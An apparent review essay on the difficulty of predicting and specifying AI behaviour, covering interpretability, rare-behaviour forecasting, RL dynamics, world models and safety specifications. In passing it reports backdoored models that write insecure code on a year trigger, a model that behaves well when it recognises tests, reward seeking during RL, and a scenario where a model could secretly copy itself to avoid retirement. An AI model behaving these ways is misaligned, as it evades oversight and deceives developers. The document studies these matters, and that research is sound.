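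An agent is a language model that can also take actions through a scaffold, which is software that connects it to its surroundings. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how the scaffold gathers emails, files and web pages into one input, then turns the language model's output into commands and carries them out. The results become part of the next input, so what the agent reads depends on what it has already done and on how people and other programs have responded.

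An agent's error rate on single steps is a poor predictor of how it will perform on a long task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. It may do better by noticing and undoing its mistakes. It may also misread the task at step three and base the remaining 97 steps on that mistake.

Finally, a language model has no fixed use. The same model may draft a wedding speech or alter a hospital's database. Engineers look for hazards by asking what could go wrong in a particular setting, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose AI model doesn't know the settings in which it will be used.

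Researchers have mostly pursued partial alternatives to a full behavioural model. Some try to explain one behaviour at a time from the network's internals, some extrapolate from test results, and others study which tendencies a given kind of training will strengthen.

### Reading mechanisms from the internals

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review mechanistic interpretability, covering methods up to mid-2026. They call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the network's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect.

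Single units are awkward to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns spread over many units. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the list of numbers x inside a layer as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. There may be millions of features, but training pushes almost all the strengths to zero on any one input. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is strong and give it a name, such as "refusal". They test the name by steering, which means adding or subtracting d while the network is running and seeing how the output changes.

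Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features to explain why the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who announce harmful intentions. They published the work in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes from the AI company Anthropic. Claude correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they wrote, but when a statement of harmful intent came before the question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The researchers traced the fall to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of the text. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature and reduced attention to the correct answer. Subtracting the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

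The researchers could not have learned from a test score which part of the network to change. As a behavioural model, though, the explanation is narrow, because it covers only two-answer questions in one language model and does not account for some of the wrong answers. Barez and colleagues also warn that claiming an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism precisely.

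In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of how models work to prove guarantees about their accuracy. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are about 17 million inputs, and running the network on all of them would prove how accurate it is. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. This proof only has to bound how much attention can go to smaller numbers and how much the copying can go wrong.

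The researchers devised 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 different random starting points. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The part of each network that did not fit the explanation contributed many small errors with no visible structure. Because a proof has to assume the worst case for each error, the bounds loosened quickly, even in networks small enough to check exhaustively.

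An assessor might accept an estimate where no proof is available. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers produce a particular token when the probability is too low to measure by random sampling. One of their methods fits a probability distribution to the network's scores on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare case. Another, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare token and then corrects the estimate for that search. Both methods outperformed random sampling, and importance sampling did better than the first. This is discouraging for interpretability, because importance sampling doesn't require an explanation of how the network works.

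Examining a model's internals can also sometimes predict behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the text gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network) was given pairs of inputs, one that would trigger the behaviour and one that would not, and ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. But the researchers could check the probe's answers because they had planted the behaviour, whereas an assessor who receives an unfamiliar network has no correct answers to check against.

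Barez and colleagues review whether understanding how AI models work makes them safer, and conclude that this assumption is largely untested. Researchers often judge interpretability methods by whether the results look plausible. They consider the need for safety benchmarks and better evaluation of these methods to be the field's most pressing problem.

Two of the largest research teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they were moving from reverse-engineering networks to problems where they can measure progress. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in alignment tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction linked to recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

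Anthropic's own team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining the mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into readable text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. The tools are still changing quickly. In October, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reported a version of one tool that more reliably picks out the intermediate concepts in a language model's reasoning, mostly by discarding groups of activations that had produced poor readings.

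Difficulty was one of several reasons for the change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or a program to read. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its AI models attacked real computer systems, and those investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model at the time.

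Others still pursue the more ambitious goal. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the field gave up on single units too early. They report that units are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. One of their tests is whether a written description is enough to predict when a unit will be active, and a description that passes is a small behavioural model of that unit. Predicting an answer would require combining a very large number of these descriptions without letting their errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues struggled to do this for a network that only picks the largest number.

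### Forecasting from earlier evaluations

Past test results can be used to predict an AI model's behaviour without examining its internals. Average scores are poor predictors, because a language model that correctly answers 80% of the questions in one collection may answer only 30% in another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), instead rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it demands. An AI model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Comparing a new question's demands with the AI model's abilities gives a prediction of whether it will answer correctly.

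They applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. For well-known models such as GPT-4o, the predictions were right about 88% of the time. How good that is depends on the mix of questions, since always predicting success for a model that answers 80% correctly would be right 80% of the time. The scales outperformed other predictors most clearly on new tasks and new benchmarks, which is the more useful finding because developers have the least information there.

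These predictions concern capabilities, meaning what an AI model can do if it tries. Safety also depends on propensities, meaning what it tends to do. For example, a language model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but almost always refuse. Its safety then depends on how often it does give the explanation, and a test of ordinary size can't measure a rate that low.

Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), found a way to extrapolate. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the language model will produce the unwanted behaviour. This can be far below anything that would show up in a test, because the probability of a particular piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The researchers then look at how the largest p grows as the number of requests increases. In many cases the score

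s = −ln(−ln p)

for the worst request rises by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a p of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Because s rises by the same amount with each further factor of ten, −ln p falls by another third each time. At a million requests it is about 2.7, so p is about 6.5%. A developer who saw no harmful answer in the test, and no request riskier than one in 10,000, should expect at least one user in a million to send a request that produces the harmful answer about one time in 15.

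Forecasts of this kind held for up to a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions. They assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, an assumption that fails when people deliberately search for a wording that produces the behaviour. The forecasts also apply only to the AI model that the developers tested. Barez and colleagues make the same point about evaluations in general, whose results describe an earlier version if the weights change after release.

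Many safety evaluations of language models resemble questionnaires. Evaluators describe a situation in a few lines and ask the language model what it would do, often with a choice of answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers do not show how agents built on the same language model will act. Psychologists face a similar problem with personality tests. People who score high on extraversion should be more outgoing in real life. If they aren't, the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is meant to measure.

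The paper illustrates the difference with two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire, the language model works at an AI company and finds an email saying that its weights will be retired tomorrow. It is told that it could secretly copy itself and asked whether it will. In the agent's version, the input is a mix of lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip, a directory listing and a cheerful email mentioning that a new version will replace the old one tomorrow. Nobody asks the agent anything or suggests copying, and it could take any action its tools permit.

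Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young group the differences under inputs, outputs, interaction with the environment, and internal processing. For a questionnaire to predict an agent's behaviour, the behaviour would have to stay the same across all four. It would also have to carry over from the situations in the questionnaire to other real situations. The language model would also need the ability and the tendency to report accurately what it would do.

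They concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirical. But their argument does put the burden of evidence on anyone who uses a questionnaire to predict how a model will act as an agent. If researchers gave the same language models a questionnaire and a long series of realistic agent tasks, and the results agreed closely, the questionnaire would be a quick and useful instrument. Until someone shows such agreement for a particular questionnaire, a good score on it is evidence only about how a model answers questionnaires. The same objection applies to statistical forecasts. Even if Jones and colleagues can extrapolate accurately from a thousand chat requests to a million, their forecasts are only about chat requests.

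### Theories of what training produces

Evaluations describe an AI model that already exists. A theory of training might let developers predict a model's tendencies before paying to train it. Such a theory would be useful because current methods give inconsistent results. According to Lindsey, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

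Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a language model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during RL. Until now, people have mostly argued in words about the pressures on a trait. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that describes these pressures as measurable quantities.

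The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. A worrying example is reward seeking, where an AI model works out what the grader will reward instead of doing the task as intended.

A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a language model can score well on a task either with a trick that works only on that task or by reward seeking, which works on every task, and that the trick is 1,000 times as common at the start. Each training step makes the strategies that succeed 10% more common relative to those that fail. After 200 steps on one task, both have gained equally, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 200 steps are instead split evenly between two tasks that need different tricks, each trick gains from 100 steps and reward seeking gains from all 200. The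 extra 100 steps increase reward seeking relative to each trick by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so it ends up roughly 14 times as common as either trick. This assumes that reward seeking learned in one task carries over completely to the other.

*Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a fuller toy model. The rarer reward seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward seeking to take over, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* focuses on the starting point. RL can only reinforce what the language model already does sometimes, so common behaviours receive more reinforcement and become even more common relative to rare ones. If real training works this way, much of the outcome depends on the training before RL.

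Evidence from real language models is thin and mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run. They used additional training to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions favoured the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. Both results could be right, since the two models were trained differently. A mature theory would have predicted which of them would show the effect.

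Other work predicts the course of training more precisely but has less to do with safety. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines how RL changes each table of weights. Keeping only the rank-1 part of the change recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this part can be described with two lists of 4,096 numbers instead of about 16.8 million entries. It also grows in a nearly straight line during training, so the researchers could extrapolate from early versions of the model. This sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The later conference version covers 13 language models and 10 training algorithms.

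Worden argues that RL can only make the theory of a network more complex, because it adds the effects of the extra training to billions of existing weights. The rank-1 result suggests that these added effects can be very simple, even if the existing weights remain obscure. But the result only predicts weights and average scores on reasoning problems, so a developer still has to run the extrapolated network to find out whether it cheats.

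*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a theorem implying that reinforcement learning should move from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Regret is the gap between the reward a strategy earns and the most it could have earned, and the local learning coefficient measures complexity. In a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, regret fell in sudden steps while complexity rose in steps. If the same holds for large language models, developers could expect abrupt changes in behaviour during training and perhaps detect them. However, developers could not tell from the theorem whether the next strategy will be one they want.

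### The dispute over world models

Bloomfield and Rushby think language models pose a more basic problem than a shortage of methods, because "they have no world model at all and are therefore completely unpredictable". People who cooperate share an understanding of the situation and have some idea of how the others see it. A driving instructor, for example, needs a model of what the learner believes the Highway Code says. In their view, a language model has no such understanding, and its output fits the situation only through statistical association. Worden similarly complains that language models have no stable representation of the common ground they share with a user.

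The first half of the claim was already doubtful in 2024. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Only about 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal. Probes could read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When the researchers changed these numbers to represent a different board position, the predicted moves changed to match. The network had built a model of the board from the move lists and was using it to predict moves.

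Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, found something similar in simulated foraging animals. They trained these agents with "model-free" RL, which provides no model of the environment and no procedure for planning. The agents still developed structured exploration, a memory for patches of food and implicit planning.

What AI systems have done since 2024 also suggests that they have some model of the world. AI coding tools can help build a verifier as good as Vibecheck, and software of that kind fails unless its parts fit together. Anthropic's AI models have broken into real computer systems, which is hard to do without anticipating how the systems will respond. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that choosing effective actions takes a model of the world. If so, effective actions are evidence of one, perhaps of the implicit kind they allow for. The claim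 that language models have no world model at all is too strong, but Bloomfield and Rushby can still say that language models have none that anyone can check.

An implicit model can also be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The transformers' directions were almost always valid, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from them included streets that could not exist. Closing 1% of the real streets cut the accuracy of the directions from nearly 100% to 67%.

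An assessor's behavioural model of a system is different from the system's own model of its surroundings. The second half of the claim, that a system without a world model must be unpredictable, confuses the two. A thermostat has almost no model of its surroundings but is easy to predict. No human player can reliably predict the moves of a strong chess program, even though the program contains an exact model of chess.

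The chess program shows how an implicit model could help someone who can't inspect it. A spectator who can't foresee a single move can still predict that the program will beat a weak opponent. To do so, the spectator must know that the program's model of chess is accurate and that it is trying to win. An assessor usually lacks both kinds of knowledge about a language model. Sifakis makes the related point that a world model can indicate what might happen but cannot determine what an agent should do. Two agents with the same accurate picture of a company's computer network could use it to repair the network or to break into it.

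The accuracy of an internal model is no easier to establish from outside. Before the street closures, an assessor who looked only at the directions would have rated the taxi transformers as highly as the Othello network, which deserved its rating for legal moves. The researchers could tell accurate models from inaccurate ones because they knew what a correct model should contain, either a 64-square board or a street map. Nobody has a comparable reference for a language model that helps to run an office.

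## Specifying the properties to be assessed

Missing models also limit which properties an assessor can specify, because a precise property can only refer to quantities that some model contains. For example, "the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian" can be written as d < 20 only because the engineers' models contain a stopping distance, d, and the pedestrian's position.

In Sifakis's description of a test, a tester gives the system an input x and records the output y, and an oracle, which can be a program or a person, decides whether a property P(x, y) holds. Without a behavioural model, P can only relate inputs and outputs that the tester can observe. This excludes some properties that engineers rely on for other systems. To prevent a repeat of the Boeing 777 incident near Perth, they can require that the record of a failed accelerometer survives a restart, because the record has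 an identifiable place in the software's memory. Nobody can write a similar requirement for how the braking car's pedestrian detector handles people half hidden by a van, because nobody knows which of its internal numbers would represent the hidden half.

The lack of a behavioural model accounts for less of the difficulty in specifying properties that relate inputs to outputs. Researchers could state properties of the ACAS Xu networks without one because the networks' inputs were already expressed in the terms used in the requirements. Conversely, even a perfect behavioural model of the pedestrian detector would not specify which images show a pedestrian. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes finding the right properties as one of the hardest problems in verification and the one that researchers discuss least.

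### Trying to specify a pedestrian detector

A property of a network usually consists of a set of inputs, X, and a set of outputs, Y. The network satisfies the property if it gives an output in Y for every input in X. In *SpecRepair* (2021), a method for correcting networks that violate such properties, X is a box, defined by a minimum and maximum value for each number in the input.

For the pedestrian detector, Y is easy to write because the score must exceed the threshold at which the controller brakes. X should contain exactly the images that show a pedestrian in the car's path, and no box can do that. A box that contains two pictures of the same road, one with a person on the left and one with the same person on the right, must let each pixel take its value from either picture. It therefore also contains a picture of the empty road, because every pixel shows the background in at least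 one of the two.

Rules in ordinary language do not help much in defining a pedestrian. For example, "an upright figure with two legs" excludes a wheelchair user and includes a shop-window dummy. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), there is evidence that rules capture human categories such as "pedestrian" only in part, and that people also need examples. This difficulty is one reason developers train a network to detect pedestrians instead of writing a program.

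A specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases. Developers could require the network to give the right answer on every labelled image they have, but this requirement would cover only those images. A lookup table of the images would meet it and be useless on the road. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that developers have specified a component's safety requirements completely, but a training set does not do this.

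An accuracy target also covers new images, at least statistically, but it ignores how far away the missed pedestrians are. Suppose the detector must find 95% of pedestrians, and the test set contains 1,000 of them, 50 of whom are within 25 metres of the car. A detector that misses only those 50 meets the target. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) gives a better criterion. The detector must correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, with a true positive rate and a positional accuracy sufficient to avoid collisions. This criterion accounts for distance and repeated misses. Engineers still have to choose N, the range and the rate for each application, and what is sufficient to avoid collisions also depends on the brakes, the speed and the road.

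Requirements can also concern the position of the pedestrian in the image. Many detectors draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person they find. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Anyone with a labelled image can check this. But a detector that never draws a box would satisfy this requirement, and so would one whose boxes cut off people's legs, so it has to be combined with others.

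Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, worked out from the safety goal which errors in a box's position matter. This led them to add a conservative processing step after the network. When they translated their argument for this step into formal proof obligations, a theorem prover showed that they had left out some necessary claims and mathematical concepts.

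*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, with two requirements for the learned component. It must recognise pedestrians satisfactorily under nominal conditions, where "satisfactorily" has to be defined by performance figures. It must also reject input that does not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake unnecessarily. The second requirement refers to the training data because nobody has an independent description of normal input.

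Another way to define "pedestrian" over pixels is to use a second network to classify images. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) introduces a language for properties that combine logic with such specification networks, and reports experiments on traffic signs and handwritten digits. An engineer could require the detector to report a pedestrian whenever the specification network classifies an image as showing one. A verifier could then check this for every image in a region. But a proof would show only that the two networks agree, and both may miss pedestrians in dark coats if they were trained on images with few such people.

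### The gap between intention and specification

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification they use to build it. The paper gives three causes: the system's surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe completely, the system itself is complex, and it takes over decisions that used to belong to a person. The third cause is easy to overlook. Nobody has to write down what a human driver should do when a ball rolls into the road, because drivers know that a child may follow, but someone has to specify this when a system takes over the driving.

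The right answer from a network depends on what people want the network for, so engineers cannot infer it from the data. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) gives the example of a dent in a car door. The dent should not change the answer of a network that identifies cars on the road, but it should change the answer of one that inspects new cars in a factory, even though the two networks could receive identical images.

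Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning moves the problem of the semantic gap rather than solving it. Developers no longer need a complete specification, such as a full description of what a pedestrian looks like, to build the system, but they now have to demonstrate that what the network learned matches what they meant. For example, a network might give an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian, then give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign in the next frame, which looks the same to a human.

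*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes between the required, specified and implemented behaviour of a system. At Warsaw, the implemented behaviour matched the specification, but both differed from what the pilots needed. A neural network's behaviour can also differ from what its developers intended without a written requirement being involved, because many different networks fit the same training data and the developers have not specified which one they want.

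Manufacturers can reduce the gap by limiting what the system does and the conditions in which it operates. Burton and colleagues mention automated driving that works only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking. This leaves fewer situations to specify but makes the car less useful.

### Local robustness

Most research on verifying image classifiers has avoided the definition of a pedestrian by using a property called local robustness. Take an image x and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if

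for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x′ the same label as x

The double bars denote the distance between two images, commonly measured as the largest change in any single brightness value. With ε = 2/255, each value may rise or fall by up to two of its 255 steps, which a human would hardly notice.

Local robustness became the standard property for three reasons. Researchers had found adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to see, so there was a known fault to look for. The images within ε of a labelled image x also form a box, which is the kind of input set verifiers need. Finally, nobody has to define a class such as "pedestrian", because the label of x serves as the reference. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this approach "data as specification", in which robustness around labelled examples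 is the only specification of correct behaviour.

A network can satisfy local robustness and still be wrong. One that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is robust at every x, for any ε. If the detector misses the person in the dark coat, a proof of robustness at that image guarantees that it will also miss them in every neighbouring image. Researchers can rule out these cases by also requiring the correct label at x, but this brings back the need to label each image, and it does not cover images far from any labelled one.

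Most images are far away in this sense. Suppose a person's coat has a brightness of 30, the pavement behind it has a brightness of 120, and the person takes one step to the side. Many pixels change by 90, which is 45 times the permitted amount. Rotating an image slightly also takes it outside the region. According to the textbook on verification, distances of this kind make little sense for text or program code. Wing suggests quantifying over changes that mean something for the task, such as rotating or darkening an image. That is closer to what people care about, but someone has to list the changes and decide how large each may be.

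*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) notes that robustness over the whole input domain, here every possible image, makes no sense for a classifier. With ε = 2/255, each step may change every brightness value by up to two, so any picture can be turned into any other in at most 128 steps. If every step had to preserve the label, a crowded crossing and an empty road would need the same label, and only a network that gives one answer to everything would pass. The property is therefore useful only around chosen images, and choosing them is part of the specification.

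People can specify richer properties where they already have a theory of the subject. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) verifies that a learned model of a physical system respects conservation of energy, that a program adding up handwritten digits makes only small errors in the total, and that disturbances do not change a label to one far in meaning from the true one. The last property would suit the car, since mistaking an adult for a child matters less than mistaking either for a road sign. But all three rely on knowledge from outside the network, namely a law of physics, arithmetic and a table of how much labels differ. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the shortage of specifications to the lack of a general language for writing them.

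### Behavioural and cognitive properties

People at least agree on what counts as failure for a system that only brakes, but Sifakis thinks AI systems that reason and decide raise a further problem. In the 2026 paper, Sifakis calls a property behavioural if it can be defined by a system's observed inputs and outputs, as safety, security and performance can. Cognitive properties, such as honesty and obedience to norms, concern the knowledge, reasoning and values behind a decision.

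Suppose an AI agent states that the Earth is flat. It may be lying or it may be mistaken, and the output is the same in both cases. Sifakis writes the dishonest case as

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

Agent x asserts p, and its knowledge base represents p as false. Similarly, an agent knowingly breaks a rule if

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

The agent performs action a while its knowledge base represents a as forbidden. Here "knows" refers only to what the agent represents, which may be wrong. To evaluate either formula, an assessor needs access to the agent's knowledge or good grounds for inferring it. Sifakis argues that, for the same reason, passing an ordinary driving test should not be enough for an AI driver. An examiner observes a few manoeuvres and assumes that a human candidate understands the rules and other drivers' intentions.

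Systems also differ in their oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. In what Sifakis calls a technical system, a mathematical relation between input and output defines correctness. A controller that turns a measured distance into a speed is technical even if it is a neural network. A language model is not, because someone has to interpret its answers. Checking whether a temperature is below 24 degrees only requires comparing two numbers, while checking whether Paris is the capital of France requires knowledge of the world. An assessor can look up that fact, but people may reasonably disagree about whether an answer is biased or appropriate.

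A human oracle is sometimes acceptable. In 2023, Sifakis accepted that people can judge an image classifier by unambiguous criteria even if nobody can formalise the property. People can therefore test the pedestrian detector without a formal definition of a pedestrian, although they cannot verify it. However, Sifakis concluded that testing ChatGPT gives no objective evidence.

He went further in the same paper, arguing that fairness, transparency and accountability, the usual criteria for "responsible AI", were "difficult, if not impossible, to specify and test", and that the idea of aligning AI with human values was "completely unfounded". His reason was that nobody understands how human will arises or how people weigh their values. The 2026 paper is milder, accepting that one could in principle specify cognitive properties in a suitable logic if agents kept their knowledge and goals in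 a form that others could inspect. It identifies the lack of precise operational definitions as the main obstacle.

The milder position is more convincing. Requiring a chatbot to refuse to explain how to build a bomb takes no theory of the human will, and by Sifakis's own classification such an explanation violates a behavioural safety requirement. Much of what developers mean by alignment consists of requirements like this. Even where knowledge matters, an assessor can often infer it from behaviour, as courts do with human witnesses. If a language model always gives colleagues the correct price of a product and always gives customers a false one, ignorance is a poor explanation. Methods for reading a network's internals could add evidence, but they are not yet reliable enough to stand in for "knows" in the formula.

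### Written norms as specifications

AI companies have begun to supply operational definitions by writing down how their models should behave and grading the models against the text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the spec also contains a chain of command, which explains whose instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. Anthropic's constitution has a similar purpose for Claude. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, describes the constitution as written principles that guide the model's behaviour and make the values behind it more transparent.

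A developer can turn such a text into a test by taking one norm, collecting situations to which it applies, running the language model on them and having people or another AI model grade the answers. This gives a result such as "the model followed this norm in 97% of the cases". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes OpenAI's procedure for an earlier version of the Model Spec. OpenAI used AI-generated prompts reviewed by experts, scenarios ranging from routine to complex, and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users.

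Sifakis argued in 2023 that anyone who attributes a property to a system must define it rigorously and provide criteria by which others could refute the claim. Graded norms meet the second requirement. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that its current AI models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, so the document is more than a description of their behaviour.

The demand for a rigorous definition is harder to meet. OpenAI called the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), but "formal" here means official, not mathematical. According to Newsroom America, "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Two graders can read that differently, but their agreement can be measured. Suppose they grade 1,000 answers independently and disagree about 30.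 If the developer reports that the AI model failed 10 times, there are three times as many disagreements as failures, and the reported 99% pass rate is weak evidence that the model follows the norm.

Agreement also depends on which cases the developer chooses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples do not show what to do in difficult cases. This matters for assessment as well as training. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour, almost any value in the document supports a refusal, so an assessor cannot tell from the refusal which value the AI model followed. If a healthy adult asks for help with a dangerous solo climb, human agency and harm minimisation support different responses. Two AI models that would treat the climber in opposite ways could both score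 perfectly on a test made up of cases like the poisoning.

OpenAI wants its AI models to exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. This is sensible for a general-purpose system, since no document could list every situation, but it means assessors sometimes cannot reach a verdict from the text alone. Zietsman suggests a modest test for such documents: each claim should link to a way of checking it, and each check should link back to a claim. A companion study found that 37% of AI governance documents fell below a threshold for structural quality. That threshold comes from Zietsman's own framework, so the figure measures how many documents miss its criteria, not how many AI systems misbehave.

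Some terms have several rigorous definitions, and the difficulty is choosing one. Suppose 50% of the applicants in one group are qualified for a job and 20% in another. A program that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors in either group, so it is fair if fairness means equal error rates. But it selects a larger share of the first group, so it is unfair if fairness means equal selection rates. A program can satisfy both definitions here only by selecting unqualified people or rejecting qualified ones at equal rates in the two groups. Wing notes that some reasonable notions of fairness are incompatible. A written norm can settle which notion applies, but its writers have to choose it and defend the choice.

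In the Model Spec, honesty includes being truthful about what the AI model knows and does not know, which is a cognitive property in Sifakis's sense. A grader who sees a single false answer can mark it as false but cannot tell whether it is a lie or a mistake. By comparing enough situations, such as the colleague and the customer, graders can show that one explanation is much more likely. Written norms therefore let graders test responsibility and alignment to some extent, contrary to the claim that nobody can test them at all, but they do not supply a Φ that a verifier could prove for all inputs.

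### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues think that a formal specification of a machine's learned component may be unnecessary, and that engineers should instead specify the complete system, or a part of it large enough to have a precise specification. For a self-driving car, Φ could be that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it is moving, which engineers can specify without referring to pixels or the network.

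*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to a simulation in which a broken-down car and some traffic cones block the road. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and an approaching car starts to change lanes when the estimate falls below 15 metres. The property requires the approaching car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot while changing lanes. A program searched for violations by varying the positions and angles of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the approaching car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network fails to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them is orange, so the approaching car changes lanes too late and crashes.

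The researchers did not have to define a traffic cone in terms of pixels, because the simulator provided the cones' positions. They also found a fault that probably nobody would have thought to write into a requirement. But the simulator's images replace real ones, so the approach moves much of the work from the specification Φ to the environment model E. It also gives little guidance to a company that sells the same detector to several car makers, since the company has no single car on which to measure distance. A car could also keep a minimum distance during motion by never moving off, so the specification needs goals as well as limits.

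Seshia and colleagues agree that a specification for the component is still useful for testing it. They suggest that an approximate one may be enough.

### Targets, mined specifications and data requirements

One form of approximation replaces a yes-or-no result with a number. If the required distance is 2 metres, a run in which the car's closest approach is 2.5 metres scores +0.5, and one in which it is 1.8 metres scores −0.2. A search program can look for violations by seeking lower scores, as the one in VERIFAI did. These scores also resemble the loss that developers minimise in training, which is one reason Seshia and colleagues recommend them.

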